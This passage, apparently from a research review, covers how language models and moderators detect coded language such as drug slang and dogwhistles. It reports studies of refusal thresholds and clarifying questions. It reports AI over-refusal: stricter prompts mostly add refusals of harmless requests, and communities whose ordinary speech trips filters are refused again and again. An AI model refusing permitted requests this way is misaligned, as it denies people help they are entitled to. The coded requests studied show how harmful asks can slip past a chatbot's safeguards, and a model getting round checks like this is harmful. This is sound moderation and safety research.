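The system prompts had a larger and more consistent effect on *c*, which averaged 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing. All 13 models had a lower *c* when the prompts stressed refusing. Clearer instructions also lowered *c* but did not reliably improve *d′*. The three newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 of the XSTest prompts, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

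At the average *d′* of about 2.37, that change in *c* raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. When harmful requests are rare, most of the additional refusals are of harmless ones. If 50 of 10,000 requests were harmful, a model with the stricter prompt would refuse about four more harmful requests and about 270 more harmless ones. These figures are only illustrative, because XSTest's safe prompts are meant to look alarming and ordinary requests would cause fewer false refusals.

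The case for caution is that the two errors are not equally bad. An innocent user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, but a buyer who gets directions to a seller may die. Zohar (2026), in *Drug Street Names*, warns that what someone buys as an oxycodone pill may contain fentanyl. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, refusing does less damage than helping when

*p* × (cost of helping a harmful user) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of refusing an innocent one)

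If 50 in 10,000 requests are harmful, refusing is justified only if helping with a harmful request is more than 199 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That is plausible when a life is at stake. Once the detector from the first example has flagged a message, the probability *p* that it is harmful is about 0.31, and the required ratio falls to 2.2. The base rate can also change, because people with something to hide will switch to a word that models always treat as innocent.

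Answering the innocent reading of an ambiguous word is often safe. A list of record shops doesn't help anyone find oxycodone, so the large cost in the formula applies only if the model answers the coded reading. Averages also hide some of the harm from refusals. One wrongful refusal is a nuisance, but a user whose community's ordinary speech triggers the filter will be refused repeatedly. The word itself is also weak evidence. In a public glossary for parents, educators and outreach workers, Zohar stresses that no single slang word proves drug use.

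Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the innocent answer could also serve the harmful purpose. An innocent answer about "blues" couldn't, but an extremist could post a slogan built around a dogwhistle unchanged. Suspicion is more reasonable for such slogans, though it has its own drawback when the phrase is also an everyday political one, such as "school choice".

### Asking, informing or refusing

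A chatbot has more choices than answering or refusing. Suppose again that someone asks where to find some blues for Saturday and gives no other context:

| Reply | If the user means music | If the user means pills |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends record shops | Solves the problem | Gives no help with buying, but no warning either |
| Asks which meaning the user intends | Costs one extra message | Lets the model decline and warn once the user explains |
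| Gives general safety information about pills | Is irrelevant and may offend | Warns the user without naming a seller |
| Refuses | Fails the user for no reason | Gives no help with buying and usually no warning |

Asking is the best first reply here because it does little harm under either reading. A buyer could lie and say "music", but would then get only music recommendations. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) scores both a clarifying question and help with the innocent reading as appropriate replies to an ambiguous request, unless the reply contains something that would be harmful under the other reading. The model spec in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from such documents, also favours a question when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it doesn't accept a strained innocent reading as an excuse for helping with something harmful.

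Models may not ask for clarification often enough for this to work. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous ones. But when the task was to answer the questions, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the questions were not about safety.

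Training or instructions can probably change this. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, system prompts that stressed clarification raised the share of clarifying replies from 32.3% to 47.4%. Those rates are much higher than Su and Cardie's, but about three quarters of the full set of prompts tested how models handle conflicting instructions or untrusted text rather than words with two meanings. The labels are also uncertain, since a human checker agreed with only 69% of a sample of 105.

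Users would soon tire of a model that asked about every ambiguous word. If only one request in 200 is coded, 199 users with innocent requests have to answer a question so that the model can identify the coded one. It makes more sense to ask when the context gives some reason for doubt or the innocent meaning isn't clearly more likely.

Giving general information is a good choice when the drug sense is likely but the user's purpose is unclear. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious. After a full answer, people most preferred a reply that gave general information without usable details. It drew less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. The nine models in the study rarely replied this way, and the reward models that developers use in training often gave such replies low scores.

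Those ratings measure how people feel about a reply, not whether it is safe. Participants liked full answers best even when playing someone with a malicious purpose. Zheng and colleagues also defined the general reply as deliberately vague, with no statement that the model was withholding anything. A vague reply may be pleasant to read, but someone in withdrawal needs to know plainly that the chatbot won't help find pills, and why.

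Safety information also has to allow for a wrong guess about the drug. "Blues" can mean oxycodone or benzodiazepines (sedatives), and Zohar points out that the name doesn't reliably show what a pill contains. A useful reply would warn about counterfeits in general and explain that naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is worth giving whenever an opioid might be involved.

A refusal makes most sense once the user has made a harmful purpose clear, or when any useful answer would be dangerous under one of the readings. A moderation system usually has fewer options, because it can't ask a post's writer what a word meant before deciding whether to remove the post. It can send the post to a human reviewer, preferably one who knows the community, as Chance and Chang recommend for language whose meaning depends on the speaker.

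## Whether recognition can keep up with new coded words

People can replace a coded word once too many outsiders recognise it. A language model learns from text collected before a fixed date, its training cutoff, so some researchers expect models to always lag behind. Others expect models to work out a new word as a human reader might, from the sentence around it or from its parts. Carpenter and colleagues designed their Pokémon-name test to check this, and their models still found nearly three in five of the opioid-related tweets.

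Older systems seem to become less accurate over time. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, ran an existing hate speech classifier on newer social media posts, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. But the newer posts came from a different dataset, so the classifier's age may not explain the whole drop.

### New words before and after the cutoff

The best evidence on current models comes from ordinary new words. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 new Korean words and expressions and established roughly when each first appeared. They then tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff. These are the averages for the 13 proprietary models:

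| Task | Words from before the cutoff (% correct) | Words from after it (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word, with no context | 34.7 | 11.1 |
| Define it, given one sentence that uses it | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Pick the word that fits a gap, from four options | 91.1 | 83.3 |

One sentence of context nearly tripled the share of post-cutoff words that the models could define, but they still failed on more than two thirds of them. The scoring counted partly correct definitions as wrong, although a moderator could often manage with one. The high scores on the last task are weaker evidence, because a model can fill a gap by ruling out three bad options even if it can't define the fourth.

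Training a model on more recent text gives it only limited knowledge of the newest words. Kim and colleagues followed five models year by year and found that each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. A word that appeared a few months before the cutoff probably had little time to spread through the training data. Web search narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The way a word is formed also affects how well models can define it. Most of the new words from institutions were strings of nouns whose parts show the meaning. Without context, the proprietary models defined 37% of these institutional words but 27% of colloquial words, half of which are blends or abbreviations that drop part of the original. A sentence of context added about 20 percentage points for colloquial words, compared with 13 for institutional ones. De Kock and colleagues found a similar difference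 in extremist slang, where compounds were easier to spot than other words.

Kim and colleagues left out old words with new meanings because it is hard to date a new meaning reliably. Much coded vocabulary consists of such words, and a familiar word is harder to notice as a code than an unfamiliar one, so the *KoAGE* results may overstate how well models recognise terms like "blues".

### The cost of being hard to detect

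Constant change also has a cost for the people who use the code, because their readers have to keep up. In May 2026, Fillies and colleagues set out this trade-off formally for algospeak. They write *d* for how heavily a writer has altered a text *θ*, and κ for the background its readers share. Understandability, *U*, is the expected share of readers who recover the original meaning. Detectability, *D*, is the probability that a moderation model flags the altered text. Both should fall as *d* rises, and the proposed curve for understandability is

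*U*(*d*) ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^(α(*d* − β)))

Here α sets how steeply understanding falls, and β is the amount of alteration at which half of readers no longer understand the text. β is higher when readers share more background, so a small community can follow coding that the general public would not. For a single text, the boundary is the lowest *d* at which *U* drops below one half. The Majority Understandable Modulation point is the average of these boundaries over many texts.

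Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered each in seven ways at five strengths, which gave 700 items. They used seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. To measure detectability, they had each model judge whether a statement contained misinformation. To measure understandability, they had the same models try to restore the altered words, and counted a restoration as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

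Detection fell consistently as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of alteration, and understanding did so in 33. In the fitted curves for code words, the median model's detection fell below one half after about 2.2 replacements in a sentence of 10 to 15 words, and its ability to restore the words did so after about 0.8. Fillies and colleagues use the detection figure in their main chart of the boundary, but they formally define the boundary by understanding, which puts it at roughly the first replacement for code words.

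Between those two points, a typical model still flagged the statement but usually could not restore the hidden words. The rest of a sentence about masks and oxygen may be enough to reveal its subject. But every statement in the set was false, so a model that treated odd wording as suspicious would also have scored well. Including altered versions of true statements would have shown how often this leads to false alarms.

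The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show where human readers stop understanding, which the boundary is supposed to describe. If people follow the same pattern, algospeak can change only as fast as a large audience can learn it, and some of that learning will happen in public, where developers can collect the explanations. Cant isn't limited in this way because only a few insiders need to understand it.

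### Describing how codes are made

A list of coded terms needs a new entry whenever a group changes its vocabulary, but the ways of making codes may change more slowly. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies codes by how they hide a meaning and how a reader recovers it. Its taxonomy has 11 classes, divided into 33 narrower mechanisms. For instance, "covidiot" is a blend from which a reader can recover "COVID" and "idiot", while "420" for cannabis is a convention that a reader has to learn.

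Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether this taxonomy helps a model find coded language. They collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from the social network Bluesky, dating from October 2025 to May 2026. Two annotators marked the coded expressions and agreed closely on which posts contained any (kappa = 0.852). About 45% did, far more than in ordinary posts, because the researchers had searched for likely examples.

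Three models then looked for coded language using the same instructions and four worked examples, with only the taxonomy in the prompt changing. The four competing taxonomies were a 2014 scheme for Chinese nicknames by Boliang Zhang and colleagues, Calhoun and Fawcett's 2023 account of self-censorship on TikTok, and two 2024 lists of algospeak strategies, one by Fillies and Paschke and one by Leal-Arenas and Corizzo. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for coded and uncoded posts.

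| Taxonomy in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.771 | 0.816 | 0.790 |
| Boliang Zhang and colleagues | 0.752 | 0.776 | 0.764 |
| Calhoun and Fawcett | 0.753 | 0.798 | 0.782 |
| Fillies and Paschke | 0.782 | 0.812 | 0.800 |
| Leal-Arenas and Corizzo | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.796 |
| Firoozfar and colleagues | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.822 |

The new taxonomy did best with every model, though the gain for Claude was small. Seven of the 12 scores for the older taxonomies were worse than those with no taxonomy, so an incomplete taxonomy can be worse than none. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from coverage.

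GPT-5.4's large gain came mostly from Bluesky. Its lead over the best alternative was 12.1 points there but only 0.8 on TikTok, which supplied 70% of the posts. The gains came mainly from higher recall. When GPT-5.4 had to mark the exact coded words, adding the taxonomy raised its recall from 0.483 to 0.623 but lowered its precision from 0.791 to 0.707. Firoozfar and colleagues consider this useful for a first screening but unsuitable for automatic enforcement.

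Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 had its lowest recall of the 11 classes on existing words and symbols that people have given a new meaning by convention. It flagged 71% of the posts that contained one, up from 56% without a taxonomy. Including such conventions in a taxonomy can make a model more likely to flag an ordinary word, but it doesn't supply the word's second meaning.

The taxonomy also helped on 800 Chinese reviews from the dataset by Wan and colleagues, although nobody had adapted it to Chinese. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.567 to 0.807 across the three models, compared with 0.443 to 0.708 without a taxonomy. This makes it more likely that the mechanisms are not specific to English-language social media.

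It is less clear whether the taxonomy helps with new codes. Firoozfar and colleagues searched for likely examples partly by using terms from earlier studies, and they do not report results by the age of a term. About 15% of the 1,737 coded expressions combined at least two mechanisms, so some new codes may be new combinations of known mechanisms, but a new mechanism would require a revised taxonomy.

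### Finding terms nobody has listed

Recognising a code in a post is easier than searching millions of posts for terms that no list includes. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues turned this search into a test in *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024), presented at the ACL conference in 2025. A system receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the dogwhistles known to occur in it, and has to find the rest. The known dogwhistles came mainly from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues.

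Every post in the first of the three collections, taken from Reddit, contained a dogwhistle. The second held about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third held seven million tweets, one million of which contained a listed term, so dogwhistles were probably much more common even in this "realistic" set than on Twitter itself.

Older methods look for words that appear in similar contexts to known dogwhistles, or that could replace them in a sentence. Sasse and colleagues' system, EarShot, compares whole posts. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the posts closest to those with known dogwhistles. In one version, a language model lists any dogwhistles in these posts. In the other, a classifier or language model filters the posts, then a keyword extractor picks out candidate terms.

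The main score is F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to precision because a person would have to check the suggestions. All values here are percentages:

| Posts | Best older method, F0.5 | EarShot, F0.5 | EarShot, precision | EarShot, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 56.3 |
| Gab | 1.9 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

EarShot was clearly better than the older methods, but it found almost nothing outside the artificial Reddit set. The Twitter percentages correspond to two correct terms out of 20 suggestions. Another version of EarShot, in which the small model Llama 3.1 8B listed the dogwhistles, found 60% of the terms on Twitter, but its precision was below 1%. A reviewer would have to reject about 105 suggestions for each correct one.

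The glossary served as the answer key, so a real dogwhistle missing from it counted as a mistake, and precision may be somewhat higher than reported. But the glossary could have been in the models' training data, which would make the task easier than finding new terms. EarShot mostly returned older, well-known terms, and Sasse and colleagues note that some terms from 2020 or later were harder to find. On Gab it tended to pick out open slurs, probably because the filter was a hate speech classifier. All the language models were small and from 2023 and 2024, so a current model might do considerably better.

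Older methods also perform poorly on improvised code. In *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* (2024), several of them had almost zero precision on euphemisms that criminals had made up for the occasion. A new method had far higher precision among its top 20 guesses, but the baseline was very low.

Song and colleagues had more success with a narrower task. Their system, JEDIS, classifies whether a given word in a sentence refers to a drug. They collected forum sentences containing any of 46 unambiguous drug names, such as ketamine. They then hid the name in each sentence and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the remaining words whether the hidden word was a drug. For comparison, they also trained it on sentences in which the hidden word was some other noun.

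JEDIS learns from sentences with the word hidden, so the ordinary meaning of "speed" or "pot" is unlikely to mislead it. But some sentences would make sense with almost any word. In Song and colleagues' example, "Oh boy do I love ketamine", "Fridays" would work just as well. JEDIS therefore has a second component that looks at the word itself, but this component gets at most a tenth of the weight in the final decision.

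None of the test sentences contained any of the 46 names, so everything JEDIS found was outside its starting list.

| Method | F1, Reddit | F1, Silk Road | Different terms found, Reddit (of 178) | Different terms found, Silk Road (of 169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best automatically built word list | 0.37 | 0.46 | 32 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.52 | 129 | 137 |
| Best other context-based method | 0.56 | 0.60 | 98 | 102 |
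| JEDIS | 0.64 | 0.63 | 101 | 113 |

JEDIS found about three times as many terms as the best word list. GPT-4o mini found even more, but with many more false alarms. On the Silk Road forum, JEDIS did only slightly better than the best other context-based method.

The starting list still matters, since recall on Reddit fell from 0.62 to 0.34 when the list had only 23 names. Adding 18 terms that JEDIS had discovered raised F1 only from 0.64 to 0.65. Song and colleagues trained and tested JEDIS on forum posts from the same period, 2008 to 2017. Their results therefore show that JEDIS can find unlisted terms, but not that a detector trained in one year would still work several years later.

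### What each remedy needs

Developers can update a system by giving it a glossary or example posts, by having it look up relevant material when a message arrives (retrieval), or by retraining the model.

| Remedy | What it needs | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | Someone who knows the group and writes the definitions | The group adopts an unlisted word, or a listed word changes its meaning |
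| Retrieval | A searchable source that covers the term, and a query that finds it | The source stops following the group or never had access to it |
| Example posts | Recent posts that really use the coded sense | The group starts using the word differently |
| Retraining | Plenty of recent text, computing power and fresh tests | New words appear after the training data ends |

A glossary is the easiest approach to correct, and even small models can use one. *From Utterances to Networks* used small models because processing roughly 100 million Reddit posts with larger ones would have cost too much. The definitions still take human work. Ali and colleagues automatically searched for words that people use much like known toxic ones, then checked the suggestions by hand and rejected 36% of them. Definitions also can't settle every case. Chance and Chang conclude that moderating reclaimed slurs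 takes contextual judgement that definitions in a prompt cannot provide.

Retrieval can draw on much more material than fits in a prompt. The system in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) looks up the relevant parts of a written hate speech policy before classifying a post. Its developers could change which groups the policy protected without retraining the model, and it was about as accurate as leading commercial systems. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that classifies a new post by a vote among the most similar decisions in a library of past cases. Moderators can change the outcome by editing the library.

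Both systems were built to handle changes in the rules rather than in vocabulary. Moderators know when the rules change, but they may not know when a word takes on a new meaning. If a library contains only musical uses of "blues", a search for cases similar to a coded post could return more posts about music and make the mistaken musical reading look better supported. The component of *Case as Judge* that represents posts also stays fixed after training, so it may not place a post with a new term near the right cases.

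Example posts can help models recognise a new coded word before anyone has written a definition, as single sentences did in *KoAGE*. They help least with initials and arbitrary symbols. Someone also has to check that the posts use the word in its coded sense, because de Kock and colleagues supplied posts about helicopters for "apache".

Retraining updates a model without taking up space in every prompt, and further training on extremist forums modestly improved de Kock and colleagues' small classifier. But it is the slowest remedy, and the *KoAGE* results suggest that a model will recognise few of the newest words even on the day training ends. JEDIS would take less work to retrain. Its developers could use new forum posts without labelling them by hand, because a drug's formal name stays the same when its street names change, but they would still have to add the names of new drugs.

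The most practical approach for a platform is probably to have a context-based detector suggest unfamiliar terms and people who know the community check them. A glossary can then supply the confirmed meanings until the next retraining. The first step is the weakest, since EarShot's results on Gab and Twitter show that a detector may find few terms or give reviewers many false leads to read.

### Sorting posts and refusing requests

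These studies concern finding, sorting or explaining coded language, and none tested whether a glossary, retrieval, example posts or retraining makes a chatbot better at refusing harmful coded requests. Firoozfar and colleagues stress that a mechanism shows how someone has hidden a meaning, not why, and that vulnerable people also use coded language to protect themselves.

Success in moderation may not carry over to chatbots. A moderation system can compare a post with thousands of others from the same community and send a doubtful one to a reviewer. A chatbot usually sees only one conversation and has to reply at once. A glossary might help it decode "blues", but could also lead it to mistake music fans' messages for coded ones. When Ceccatelli and colleagues told speech models to clarify unclear requests before answering, refusals of harmless requests rose sharply.

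A direct test could compare a chatbot's responses to coded and plain requests, which DOGBENCH did not do, both with and without each remedy. The coded requests would use terms that appeared after the chatbot's training cutoff. A useful remedy would bring the refusal rate for coded requests closer to the rate for plain ones without changing the answers to innocent messages.
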